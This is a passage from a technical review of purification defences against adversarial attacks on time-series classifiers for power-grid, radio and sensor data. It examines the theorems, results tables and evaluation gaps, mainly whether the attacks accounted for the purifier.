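This comparison makes the noise look more effective than it is. Nobody could tell from a single reading whether an attacker had changed it by 0.05, but the readings together contain much more evidence. If an attacker raises all 14,760 voltage readings in a window by 0.05, averaging them reduces the random error to about 0.0007 but leaves the shift at 0.05. A classifier that adds up evidence across the window could respond to this shift almost as strongly as it would without the noise. The noise estimator is meant to remove the shift,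 but if real voltages often shift in this way, a well-trained estimator should leave it in place.

More noise would hide larger patterns, including the event itself. The backward process might then produce a realistic window of the wrong class, which *NADD* (2026) calls a purification error. Cheng and colleagues chose the noise level by testing 108 combinations of settings on the validation data. The chosen level, 0.082, is near the bottom of the range they searched, which ran from about 0.035 to 0.90. They don't specify whether the validation windows were clean or perturbed. If the windows were perturbed, the chosen level suits attacks on the classifier alone, and a different level might work better against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

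### Two theorems about distance

Cheng and colleagues explain the defence with two theorems. According to both, the distance between a clean window x and its attacked version x′ shrinks as they pass through the purifier.

The first theorem concerns the forward step:

‖x′₄ − x₄‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

The proof adds the same noise ε to the clean window x and the perturbed window x′, so the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving x′₄ − x₄ = √ᾱ₄ · (x′ − x). Since √ᾱ₄ ≈ 0.997, the perturbation shrinks by only about 0.3%. The signal shrinks by the same proportion, so the perturbation is as large relative to the signal as before.

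The result also depends on using the same noise for both windows. With separate draws, the distance for an FGSM perturbation would grow from about 12 to about 31 because the noise would differ. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which studies image purifiers, also disputes that forward noising protects mainly by bringing clean and attacked data closer together, and attributes most of the protection to randomness.

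The second theorem covers each backward step:

‖x′ₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ‖x′ₜ − xₜ‖

This holds only under an assumption about the noise estimator. One reading shows what the estimator has to do. Suppose that the clean value is 0.50, the attacker raises it to 0.55, and the noise draw is −0.5. At level 4, the reading becomes

0.9967 × 0.55 + 0.0817 × (−0.5) ≈ 0.507

If the estimator returns the exact noise, −0.5, the clean estimate is 0.55, the attacked value. To recover 0.50, the estimator must return about +0.11, which includes the attacker's change as part of the noise even though the purifier did not add that change.

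The theorem assumes that the estimator does almost exactly this. Write Δ for the difference x′ₜ − xₜ. The proof requires the estimated noise to change by

Δ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) + γ, with ‖γ‖ ≤ Cₜ · ‖Δ‖

The first term is the change that would assign all of Δ to noise, and γ is the error. For the step from level 4 to level 3, the first term has length 12.2 ‖Δ‖ and Cₜ is about 0.99, so the estimator may miss the ideal change by at most 8%. If γ = 0 at every step, both windows end up at the same output and the attack disappears. If the estimator's output does not respond to Δ, dividing by √ᾱₜ restores the perturbation to about its original size.

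Making this assumption is therefore close to assuming that the purifier works. Because the estimator trains on random noise, there is some reason to expect the assumption to hold for perturbations that resemble random noise. An attacker who knows about the purifier would look for a Δ that violates the assumption.

The proof also has a gap. The theorem's condition limits the change in the estimator's loss, a single number that measures the size of its error. The proof uses this as a limit on the change in the error itself, which has a direction as well as a size. For example, errors of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally large, so the loss stays the same when one replaces the other, even though the error changes considerably.

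Even where the theorem holds, a smaller distance does not guarantee the correct label. In the earlier attack study, Cheng and colleagues turned normal windows into apparent oscillations with perturbations whose 2-norm averaged 3.16. If a purifier removed 70% of a perturbation with a norm of 12.1, the remainder would have a norm of 3.6 and could still cause a misclassification if it pointed in a harmful direction.

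Cheng and colleagues measured the average distance between the clean and attacked data, and found that it fell in both phases, mostly early in the backward process. Liu and Wei's image experiments suggest how this distance can fall even when the reconstruction is poor. With the noise fixed, diffusion models shrank the average spread of slightly different versions of an image from 1.004 to 0.241. When the noise varied, the outputs from a single image had a spread of 3.28. The purifier can therefore bring two similar inputs closer together while moving both away from the clean original. Liu and Wei also found that this compression mainly shrinks differences that don't resemble real variation between images, and largely preserves those that do.

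### Results against five attacks

The test results are F1 scores, given as percentages. For one class, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where the precision P is the share of windows labelled as that class that belong to it, and the recall R is the share of windows in that class that are labelled correctly.

| Attack | No purifier | Diffusion | Singular-value filter | Low-pass filter | Feature squeezing | Event decomposition |
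|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| FGSM | 51.3 | 92.7 | 82.6 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 38.1 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 58.0 |
| BIM | 42.2 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 92.7 | 86.8 | 94.4 |
| DeepFool | 51.2 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 94.1 | 89.1 | 96.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 91.4 | 80.1 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 38.2 |

The diffusion purifier gives the best score against every attack except DeepFool and lowers the score on clean data by only 0.6 points. Its advantage is clearest under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes the undefended classifier almost useless.

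The singular-value filter comes closest. It breaks the measurements from all the units into shared patterns and keeps only the strongest. This suits grid data because many units respond to the same event, while a perturbation can differ from one unit to the next. Event decomposition extracts the part of a window that describes the event, using a related method originally meant for filling in missing PMU data. Feature squeezing rounds each measurement and averages it with its neighbours.

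The low-pass filter is a weak baseline. It removes frequencies above 10 Hz, but data sampled 30 times a second contain nothing above 15 Hz, so the filter keeps two-thirds of the available range. A lower cutoff might remove more of the perturbation, but also more of the signal from fast events. Cheng and colleagues describe how they searched for the diffusion model's settings but don't mention tuning the filters.

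Some of the attacks also look easy to undo. BIM and PGD differ mainly in their starting points and do similar damage to the undefended classifier, but the low-pass filter brings the score back to 92.7% after BIM and only 60.4% after PGD. BIM's perturbations may be smaller, since PGD begins with random noise. DeepFool is supposed to continue until the label changes, yet it leaves the undefended score at 51.2%, so it may have stopped too early. When it succeeds, it stops just past a class boundary, and a slight disturbance can push the window back across. The paper doesn't give the size of the DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which makes it hard to compare scores across attacks.

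The comparison includes neither an autoencoder nor an adversarially trained classifier. Cheng and colleagues say that adversarial training usually protects better than purification, so the comparison does not show whether the diffusion model is the best defence for this classifier.

### Keeping up with the grid

At 30 measurements a second, a new one arrives every 33.3 milliseconds. To keep pace on one processor, the purifier has to finish within that time. Cheng and colleagues measured the average processing time per incoming measurement:

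| Number of units | Diffusion | Singular-value filter | Low-pass filter | Event decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 ms | 12 ms | under 1 ms | 37 ms |
| 80 | 24 ms | 27 ms | 1 ms | 85 ms |
| 120 | 29 ms | 45 ms | 2 ms | 130 ms |
| 160 | 34 ms | 76 ms | 3 ms | 178 ms |

The diffusion purifier's time grows slowly with the number of units because a graphics processor handles many units in parallel. It meets the limit with 120 units, but with 160 it takes 34 milliseconds per measurement, which is just over the limit and would put it about 20 milliseconds further behind every second. The group's earlier data from the Eastern Interconnection had 179 usable units, so a grid of that size would need a faster processor or less frequent purification, perhaps after every second measurement. These times exclude the classifier.

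### Attacking through the purifier

Cheng and colleagues define the attack as

maximise over η: L(f(x + η), y)

where η is the perturbation and f is the classifier. The purifier g appears in their definition of the defence, f(g(x)), but not in the attack. None of the five attacks in the experiment used the purifier's gradient. The 91.4% is therefore a result against a defence-unaware attacker, and so are the scores of the four filters.

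An adaptive test would be straightforward because the forward step is a multiplication and an addition, and each backward step runs one differentiable neural network. An attacker can run PGD with exact gradients through all three purifier steps and the classifier, averaging over several noise draws at each PGD step. If computing a gradient takes three times as long as purification, a 100-step attack with ten draws per step would spend about a minute per window on the purifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack of this kind on an image purifier with nine steps, compared with three in the grid purifier. An earlier attempt in the same work, which trained a separate network to imitate a diffusion purifier, had failed.

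Such an attack would probably look for changes that resemble real events, such as a slight voltage dip or a faint oscillation across many units, because the estimator has learned to preserve these patterns and the classifier has learned to respond to them. Its success would depend partly on the size of real events. If a genuine oscillation is much larger than 0.05, the attacker may not be able to imitate one within the budget, and the purifier could still provide useful protection. The published scores don't show whether the attack would succeed, or whether the diffusion model would still beat the singular-value filter, since an attacker could adapt to both.

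Results on other types of data give reason for caution. Researchers have also put diffusion purifiers in front of sound and image classifiers, and Liu and Wei describe how better attacks on the image purifier DiffPure lowered its estimated accuracy from 70.64% to about 46%.

Later studies of grid data have developed stronger attacks but do not appear to have used them on a purifier and classifier together. In *A Hybrid Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Power System Event Classifiers*, Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) attacked the ResNet-50 classifier using only its outputs. Their method creates 16 perturbed copies of a window, raising or lowering each of its 57,600 numbers in every copy, so that no two numbers follow the same sequence of changes across the copies. The classifier's outputs for these 16 inputs give a rough estimate of the gradient's signs. The same attack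 could target the full pipeline, although the purifier's random noise would make the estimates less reliable unless the attacker averaged repeated queries.

A year later, Cheng, Yu and Follum added gradients from a substitute network in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability* (2025). With at most 1,000 queries per window, the attack's success rate against ResNet-50 rose from 42.65% to 63.35%. They allowed a 2-norm of up to 40, equivalent to changing every reading by about 0.17 standard deviations, which is more than three times the limit in the purifier study. They also required the signal-to-noise ratio to stay within 1 decibel of its original value, based on a natural variation of 1.6 decibels in two years of PMU data. A future test of the purifier could use the same rule to justify its attack budget. They did not use a purifier and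 left stronger defences to future work.

Asif, Mali and colleagues, in *Context-Aware Evasion of PMU-Based Intrusion Detection Systems in Wide-Area Control*, trained an attacker on the scores of an intrusion detector for simulated PMU data. This raised the share of attacks that the detector missed from about 5% to 95%, but the detector had no purifier in front of it. Acharya, Al Sardy and colleagues (2026), in *ADVIS-G*, used autoencoders as a reconstruction defence, to clean images made from smart-grid network traffic. Under an iterative attack with momentum, the best autoencoder raised the F1 score from 0.5 to 0.92, compared with 0.7 for adversarial training. The abstract lists three gradient attacks on the intrusion detector but none computed through the autoencoder.

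## Radio signals: predicting the clean signal in one step

The grid purifier adds noise to a window of measurements and removes it in three steps. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a radio purifier that adds no noise and runs its network only once. They used a method called flow matching to train the network, a one-dimensional Transformer, to predict clean signals. They report that the purifier beats adversarial training under every attack they tried, with a twelfth as much training. However, the pattern of their results suggests that they computed the attacks on the classifier alone.

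### Flow matching

Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, proposed a way to train a network that gradually turns noise into data. In the simplest version, each training example mixes a clean signal x with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

The time t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean signal. As t increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from ε to x at a constant velocity:

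v = x − ε = (x − xₜ) / (1 − t)

The second form gives the velocity as the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. For example, if one measurement is 0.6 and its noise is −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.85 is 0.51 − 0.06 = 0.45. The velocity is 1, so the value reaches 0.6 after the remaining 0.15 units of time.

The network receives only xₜ and t. As in a diffusion model, many clean signals fit the same mixture, so the network learns to output the average of the possible velocities. This average would be impractical to compute, but Lipman and colleagues proved that training on one pair of signal and noise at a time gives the same gradients, on average, as training on it directly. To generate new data, a program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities.

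### Predicting the signal instead of the velocity

Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, kept this training method but changed what the network predicts. Their image generator, JiT ("Just image Transformers"), outputs an estimate x̂ of the clean image, from which they calculate the velocity:

v̂ = (x̂ − xₜ) / (1 − t)

They argue that images lie near a set of low dimension, whereas noise varies in every dimension. A network too narrow to represent all the noise may therefore still represent the image. They tested this by training networks on image patches of 768 numbers and scoring the generated images by FID, which measures their statistical distance from real ones. The FID was 8.6 when the network predicted the clean image, 97 when it predicted velocity and 372 when it predicted noise.

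This advantage probably doesn't apply to the radio purifier. Its patches have 32 numbers each and its Transformer is 256 features wide, so it can easily represent noise. When Li and He used patches of 48 numbers in a network 768 features wide, all three choices gave an FID of about 3.5. Predicting the clean signal is still convenient for a purifier, because the network produces the finished output in a single run.

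Both JiT and the radio purifier still measure the training error in terms of velocity. Subtracting the true velocity from the predicted one gives (x̂ − x) / (1 − t), so the loss is

L = average of ‖v̂ − v‖² = average of ‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)²

An error in the predicted clean signal therefore has a weight of 1/(1 − t)², which is about 11 at t = 0.70, about 44 at t = 0.85 and 100 at t = 0.90. This weighting favours accuracy on lightly noised signals, the range in which the purifier works.

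The effect also depends on how often training uses such values of t, which Liu and colleagues don't specify. JiT's default settings favour noisier mixtures, and fewer than one training example in a thousand has t above 0.85. If Liu and colleagues kept those settings, they trained the network on few examples at the noise level they chose for the defence.

### From patches to a new signal

Each input is a recording of 1,024 samples in two channels, I and Q. The purifier processes it as follows:

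1. A convolution divides the recording into 64 patches of 16 samples and turns each patch into 32 features.
2. A second convolution expands the 32 features to 256.
3. Six Transformer layers combine information from different patches.
4. A linear layer turns the features back into a signal of the original size.

Liu and colleagues describe the first two steps as a bottleneck, after a similar design in JiT. JiT's version can reduce a patch from 768 numbers to 128. But in the radio network, a patch of 16 samples in two channels has 32 numbers, so mapping it to 32 features doesn't compress it. Any tendency to discard perturbations therefore has to come from training on noisy signals. The codebook purifier, by contrast, limits the whole recording to 448 bits.

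To purify a signal, Liu and colleagues feed it to the network with a fixed start time, such as 0.85, and pass the output directly to the classifier. This is equivalent to following the predicted velocity to t = 1 in a single step:

xₜ + (1 − t) · v̂ = xₜ + (x̂ − xₜ) = x̂

JiT takes 50 steps by default to generate an image from pure noise, but a purifier starts much closer to the clean signal, where a single step can work better. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) found that standard image classifiers were more accurate after one-step denoising than after full multi-step denoising.

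### Different inputs in training and use

At t = 0.85, the network trains on 0.85x + 0.15ε, a slightly scaled-down signal with Gaussian noise. During defence, it receives x + δ, an unscaled signal with an adversarial perturbation and no added noise.

This mismatch could damage even a clean signal. If the network has learned to reverse the shrinking by multiplying by 1/0.85, it will make a full-size signal about 18% too large. At a start time of 0.70, the excess would be 43%. The network may also remove fine detail as if it were the missing noise.

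Other purifiers avoid this problem by preparing the input to match the training data. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* adds noise at a level matched to the diffusion model's. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) purifies images with flow matching, and one version first computes 0.85x + 0.15ε, with the same start time of 0.85. Liu and colleagues present adding no noise as an advantage but don't compare it with using a matched input. Multiplying the signal by the start time would test how much of the damage comes from the difference in scale.

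The signals used for training also contain receiver noise, with a tenth of the power of the transmitted signal. If a recording has a root mean square of one, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.30, twice that of the noise added at t = 0.85. Because the network trains to reproduce the recordings, it learns to keep some of this noise. Even an ideal denoiser that knew the transmitted waveform would, on average, retain this share of the receiver noise:

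0.85² × 0.30² / (0.85² × 0.30² + 0.15²) ≈ 74%

A perturbation that resembles receiver noise could survive for the same reason. Receiver noise also varies independently from sample to sample, so these recordings lie further from a low-dimensional set than the argument for the defence assumes.

### Choosing the start time

The recordings come from RadioML 2018.01A, which has 2.56 million signals with 24 modulations. *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that random guessing is 4.2% accurate. Liu and colleagues used the signals with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, and their classifier was a residual network. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, after purification with different start times.

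| Test | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 37.69 | 43.62 | 53.50 | 70.00 | 80.39 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 38.97 | 42.93 | 44.97 | 42.30 | 37.89 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 36.70 | 39.80 | 38.63 | 37.10 | 34.07 |
| BIM, ε = 0.1 | 40.03 | 43.20 | 44.67 | 40.27 | 34.47 |
| BIM with momentum, ε = 0.1 | 39.40 | 41.67 | 39.23 | 34.60 | 29.50 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.1 | 32.33 | 36.27 | 41.00 | 46.73 | 49.30 |
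| DeepFool, 5 steps | 34.22 | 41.42 | 50.46 | 60.12 | 71.50 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 iterations | 36.33 | 40.25 | 46.67 | 61.25 | 70.67 |

A lower start time makes the network treat more of the input as noise. At a start time of 0.70, PGD has almost no further effect, but the classifier already misclassifies most clean signals after purification. At 0.90, clean accuracy is much higher, but more of the perturbation remains. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 is highest at a start time near 0.80, and the best start time is lower for stronger perturbations.

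High start times may also encourage the network to copy its input, because the input is already close to the target. *FMVP* (2026) describes a similar problem in a flow-matching video purifier that changed its inputs too little to remove the attack. Hiding random parts of the video forced the network to reconstruct them, and hiding 50% to 60% of the video worked best.

The best setting for a real system depends on how often attacks occur. Raising the start time from 0.80 to 0.90 raises accuracy on clean signals by 26.9 percentage points and lowers it by 7.1 points under PGD at ε = 0.1. Average accuracy would therefore be higher at 0.90 unless an attacker perturbed more than about 79% of the signals.

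Liu and colleagues chose a start time of 0.85 for their comparison with adversarial training, as a compromise between clean and robust accuracy. They say they chose it without information about the attacks, but they justify it with results under the same attacks that they use in the comparison. The test would have been fairer if they had chosen the start time using a separate set of signals and attacks.

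### The gains over adversarial training

Liu and colleagues compared the purifier with adversarial training, for which they fine-tuned the classifier on PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.16. They report the purifier's advantage as relative gains, which look larger than the differences in percentage points. On clean signals, for example, the purifier scored 70.00%, a relative gain of 10.20%, so the adversarially trained classifier scored 70.00/1.102 ≈ 63.5%, or 6.5 points less.

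For attacks tested at several budgets, they report only the smallest relative gain. The ranges below show what that gain would be in percentage points at budgets from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Test | Purifier's accuracy | Relative gain | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 70.00% | 10.20% | 6.5 |
| PGD | 37.10–42.30% | at least 20.58% | at least 6.3–7.2 |
| BIM | 35.40–40.27% | at least 21.80% | at least 6.3–7.2 |
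| BIM with momentum | 22.83–34.60% | at least 4.09% | at least 0.9–1.4 |
| AutoAttack | 37.83–46.73% | at least 42.91% | at least 11.4–14.0 |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 60.12% | 99% | 30.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 iterations | 61.25% | 91% | 29.1 |

The purifier also trained much faster, taking 1.21 hours on one graphics card compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training. But 14.68 hours is still practical for many users, and these figures exclude the computation the purifier adds to every later classification.

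### Signs that the attacks ignored the purifier

Liu and colleagues define an attack as a perturbation that changes the output of the classifier C. The purifier doesn't appear in this definition, and they don't describe computing gradients through it. Their results also look more like what attacks on the classifier alone would produce.

At a start time of 0.85 and ε = 0.1, classification accuracy on the purified signals was higher under AutoAttack (46.73%) than under PGD (42.30%). This is unexpected because AutoAttack should normally do at least as much damage as PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed two of its four attacks as improved versions of PGD. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack for 10 iterations instead of the usual 100, which may have weakened it, but they also ran PGD for only 10.

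The result makes more sense if both attacks targeted the classifier alone. AutoAttack then needed only one perturbation that fooled the unprotected classifier, and some of its component attacks are designed to change the label rather than maximise the loss. Such a perturbation may barely cross a class boundary, as DeepFool's do, so the purifier can easily undo it. Accuracy under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also rises steadily with the start time, as it does under AutoAttack.

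The momentum attack gives another clue. It follows BIM but bases each step on an accumulated gradient g:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here μ controls how much weight earlier steps keep. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found that momentum mainly helps perturbations transfer to other models. On the image classifier they attacked directly, the attack succeeded every time with or without momentum. When they gave the same perturbed images to a different classifier, the attack succeeded 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without.

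With the radio purifier at 0.85, adding momentum to the attack lowered accuracy from 40.27% to 34.60% at ε = 0.1, and from 35.40% to 22.83% at ε = 0.2. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's transferability. That explanation fits if they computed the perturbations on the classifier alone and then passed them through the purifier, but momentum can also improve a short attack on the full pipeline.

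The results at a start time of 0.70 are weaker evidence. Accuracy under PGD and BIM at ε = 0.1 was slightly higher than on clean signals, and a working attack on the full pipeline should not improve its accuracy. However, the clean and attacked results may come from different samples of signals, since most of the PGD and BIM percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 3,000 and several of the clean ones don't. With 3,000 signals, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 0.9 points.

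### What this means for the comparison

An attack on an adversarially trained classifier targets the whole defence. If Liu and colleagues attacked that classifier directly but computed the perturbations used against the purifier without including the purifier, they gave the two defences different tests. In that case, the reported gain of at least 6 points under PGD doesn't show that the purifier is more robust than adversarial training.

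An unequal test would favour the purifier most when perturbations transfer poorly, and the gains fit this pattern. They are largest under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, whose small perturbations are closely fitted to one model, and smallest under the momentum attack, whose perturbations transfer best.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, warn that a defence can look robust in such a test simply because its weaknesses differ from those of the original classifier. One example is High-level Guided Denoiser, an image purifier that also runs its network once. Its accuracy was 75% in that type of test but fell to zero under a stronger attack limited to changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) also reports that this denoiser was not robust.

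FlowPure is a closer comparison. One version adds no noise and learns to turn attacked images directly into clean ones. Collaert and colleagues measured its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 92.23% when PGD targeted only the classifier, 13.34% when the attack used BPDA to account for the purifier, and 1.17% under DiffHammer, a stronger adaptive attack. The version that adds noise averaged 43.12% under DiffHammer, so leaving out the noise may remove some real protection. The radio purifier trains on Gaussian noise rather than attacked signals, so its accuracy could fall by a different amount.

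The radio purifier would be simple to test adaptively because it has no random choices or codebook. An attacker needs neither EOT nor BPDA and can run PGD with exact gradients through the Transformer and classifier together. A fair comparison would use this attack against the purifier and PGD with the same settings against the adversarially trained classifier. A second comparison could give both defences perturbations computed on the original classifier, to measure their resistance to an attacker who knows about neither. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests an image purifier separately against an attacker with access only to the classifier and one with full knowledge of the defence.

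## Repairing the classifier's internal features instead of its input

FeMPure, a purifier that Mubarak Abdu-Aguye developed for a doctorate at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, repairs the values that the classifier computes from the input series and leaves the series itself unchanged. Unlike the grid and radio purifiers, it was tested against attackers who knew about the defence as well as attackers who did not.

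### Starting with simple filters

The work began with the input, when Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *On the Effects of Filtering Methods on Adversarial Timeseries Data*, applied four simple filters to clean and perturbed single-channel series from five public datasets. They wanted to know whether filtering could purify the perturbed series, because they considered existing attack detectors inaccurate and too dependent on the type of attack. The abstract compares the filters' benefits but does not describe any of them as a working defence.

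The same pair had already identified the main difficulty in a paper on detection, *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*. A low-pass filter, which removes fast changes and keeps slow ones, must be carefully designed and tuned for each kind of data, or it will damage the signal along with the perturbation.

Filtering also fails if the harmful perturbation is slow. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* tested classifiers of heart and brain recordings and found that perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz lowered performance most steeply. Suppose a heart recording has 360 readings a second and a filter averages each reading with the two before it and the two after it. A ripple that changes sign at every reading shrinks by 80%, but a 5 Hz wave shrinks by less than 1%. To cancel the 5 Hz wave, the filter would have to average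 over a fifth of a second, about twice the length of the sharp spike in a normal heartbeat. This would flatten the spike too.

### Detecting attacks instead

The detection paper took a different route, using recurrence plots. A recurrence plot turns a series of T points into a T × T image in which the brightness at position (t, u) is the difference between two measurements:

R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|

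A repeating signal gives a regular pattern in the plot, and a perturbation adds small blemishes. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar processed each plot with two standard image operations, one meant to suppress small blemishes and the other to amplify them. A clean plot should change little under either. The two researchers summarised the original and the two processed plots with two numbers each, and trained an outlier detector on these six numbers, using only clean series.

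Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar ran the detector on all 85 datasets of the 2015 UCR archive, where it significantly outperformed an earlier detector that had failed completely on 13 of them. It was 3.65 times as fast on average, but slower on the longest series, because the plot's size grows with the square of the series length. They tested only attackers who didn't know about the detector, and left defence-aware attacks to future work.

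A detector can only reject a suspicious series, which leaves a heart monitor or grid operator without a label. In *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification*, Abdu-Aguye (2025) cites the limitations of detection as the reason for turning to purification.

### The argument from local smoothness

Many image purifiers rely on neighbouring pixels being similar. Two of the image defences cited in the filter study use inpainting, which fills in part of an image from its surroundings. Abdu-Aguye argues that time series lack this local smoothness, so a purifier has less information from which to rebuild a damaged point.

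Part of the difference comes from the number of neighbours. A pixel has eight, whereas a point in a single-channel series has two. If every neighbour carries an independent random error of the same size, averaging eight reduces the error to 35% of that size, and averaging two reduces it only to 71%.

How fast the signal changes between measurements also matters. For a sine wave with P measurements per cycle, the average of a point's two neighbours is

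cos(2π/P) · x(t)

This recovers 99.8% of the true value with 100 measurements per cycle, 95% with 20, and half with six, but it always gives zero with four.

The argument therefore applies to some series much more than others. A radio recording of random data at two samples per symbol offers little to interpolate from, while a densely sampled hand movement is very smooth. Dau and colleagues found that smoothing even improved a nearest-neighbour classifier on the CBF dataset. For smooth series, a better reason to distrust filters is that slow perturbations damaged the heart and brain classifiers.

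### Redundancy in feature maps

Abdu-Aguye used the redundancy inside the network. A convolutional layer slides many short filters along the series, and each filter produces a new series called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters turns 150 measurements into 64 maps, or about 9,600 numbers. Many of the maps respond to the same event in the signal, so a repair module could use the less damaged maps to correct the others.

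The table shows how much the maps from two eight-weight filters change when an attacker with a budget of 0.1 perturbs the series. Every weight in the first filter is 0.5, while the weights in the second alternate between 0.5 and −0.5.

| Change to the series | Map from the first filter | Map from the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple: +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, … | 0 | +0.4, −0.4, +0.4, … or the reverse |
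| Shift: +0.1 at every point | +0.4 | 0 |

Both perturbations grow fourfold in one map and vanish from the other. If the two maps usually rise and fall together on clean series, a module that receives both can estimate what the damaged one should contain. The attacker also can't freely choose the damage to each map, because all 9,600 numbers depend on the same 150 measurements.

The network computes its feature maps from the perturbed series, so they can't hold more information about the original series than the perturbed series does. A purifier in front of the classifier could, in principle, run the same filters and make the same repair. Working on features can make the repair easier to learn, but it can't recover anything the attacker has erased from the input.

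Redundancy among the feature maps is also not enough to detect an attack, because the network computes the maps correctly even for a perturbed series. The module therefore has to learn which combinations of features are typical of clean series. An attacker who knows this can look for a perturbation whose features are typical of the wrong class.

### Wavelets

In *Feature Map Purification for Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Timeseries Classifiers* (December 2024), Abdu-Aguye describes FeMPure as a lightweight, pluggable, wavelet-based network with its own training and supervision method.

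A wavelet transform splits a series into a coarse version and the details needed to restore it. The Haar transform, the simplest kind, does this with pairs of neighbouring values. It stores the average of each pair and half the difference between the first value and the second. (Many programs use a different scaling, which doesn't affect the idea.) For the feature map (2, 4, 5, 5), the averages are 3 and 5, and the half-differences are −1 and 0. Adding each half-difference to its average gives back the first value of the pair, and subtracting it gives the second:

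3 + (−1) = 2, 3 − (−1) = 4

5 + 0 = 5, 5 − 0 = 5

Applying the same step to the averages gives a still coarser version, a single average of 4 with a half-difference of −1. Each coefficient covers a particular stretch of time, so a brief burst in the signal affects only a few coefficients at the finest level. A Fourier transform describes the whole series as a sum of waves, so the same burst would spread across many frequencies.

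The next table applies the changes of 0.4 from the filter example to this map.

| Change to the feature map | Values | Averages | Half-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 5 | −1, 0 |
| Ripple | 2.4, 3.6, 5.4, 4.6 | 3, 5 | −0.6, 0.4 |
| Shift | 2.4, 4.4, 5.4, 5.4 | 3.4, 5.4 | −1, 0 |

The transform is lossless, so it removes no perturbation by itself, but it separates fast changes from slow ones so that a network can treat them differently. Deleting the half-differences would remove the ripple, but it would also remove the genuine rise from 2 to 4, leaving (3, 3, 5, 5). A better repair would restore the half-differences to −1 and 0, which requires evidence from other maps or from what the network learned in training. The shift is harder to detect because (2.4, 4.4, 5.4, 5.4) could easily be the map of a slightly stronger signal.

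### Teaching a module to repair features

An image system shows one way to supervise such a module. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) looks for defects by comparing the features of a new image with those of a few normal ones. Its input-level defence lets some of the perturbation through, so a second module repairs the features before the comparison. Training takes the available normal images, adds random noise or adversarial perturbations, and records the features before and after. Write p for a clean feature, p̃ for its perturbed version and r for the repair module. With squared errors, the training loss would be

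average of ‖r(p̃) − p‖² + λ · ‖r(p) − p‖²

The first term rewards turning perturbed features back into clean ones. The second penalises changes to clean features, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the module could learn to "correct" every input and so lower accuracy on clean ones.

This training needs no labels and can leave the rest of the network's weights fixed, but its results depend on the perturbations used to make the pairs. A module trained on PGD perturbations may repair those well but others badly, a weakness that adversarial training shares. As in an autoencoder, squared error can also give too little weight to small features that decide the label.

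Earlier modules for image classifiers also repaired features rather than deleting them. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) divides a feature map into activations that help the classifier predict correctly and activations that cause errors under attack. Previous methods switched off the second group, but this module adjusts them because they may still contain useful evidence. It improved existing adversarial training methods by up to 8.57%. *Harmonizing Feature Maps* (2024) is closer to the redundancy argument because it links a layer's channels in a graph and uses context from other channels to correct contaminated ones.

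Both image modules can be combined with adversarial training, so a gain reported for the combination is not evidence that repair alone would be enough. Abdu-Aguye instead compares FeMPure against adversarial training as an alternative defence, which is a more demanding test.

### The two threat models

Let φ be the layers before the repair module, r the module and h the layers after it. The original classifier computes h(φ(x)), and the defended one computes h(r(φ(x))). The defence-unaware attack raises the loss L(h(φ(x + δ)), y), and a fully informed one raises L(h(r(φ(x + δ))), y), so its gradient passes back through h, r and φ. The wavelet transform doesn't block this gradient, because it only adds, subtracts and rescales, which makes its own gradient exact and the same for every input. If the rest of the module is an ordinary network without random choices, the attacker needs neither BPDA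 nor EOT. However, a step that sets small coefficients to zero would block the gradient through each coefficient while it stays at zero.

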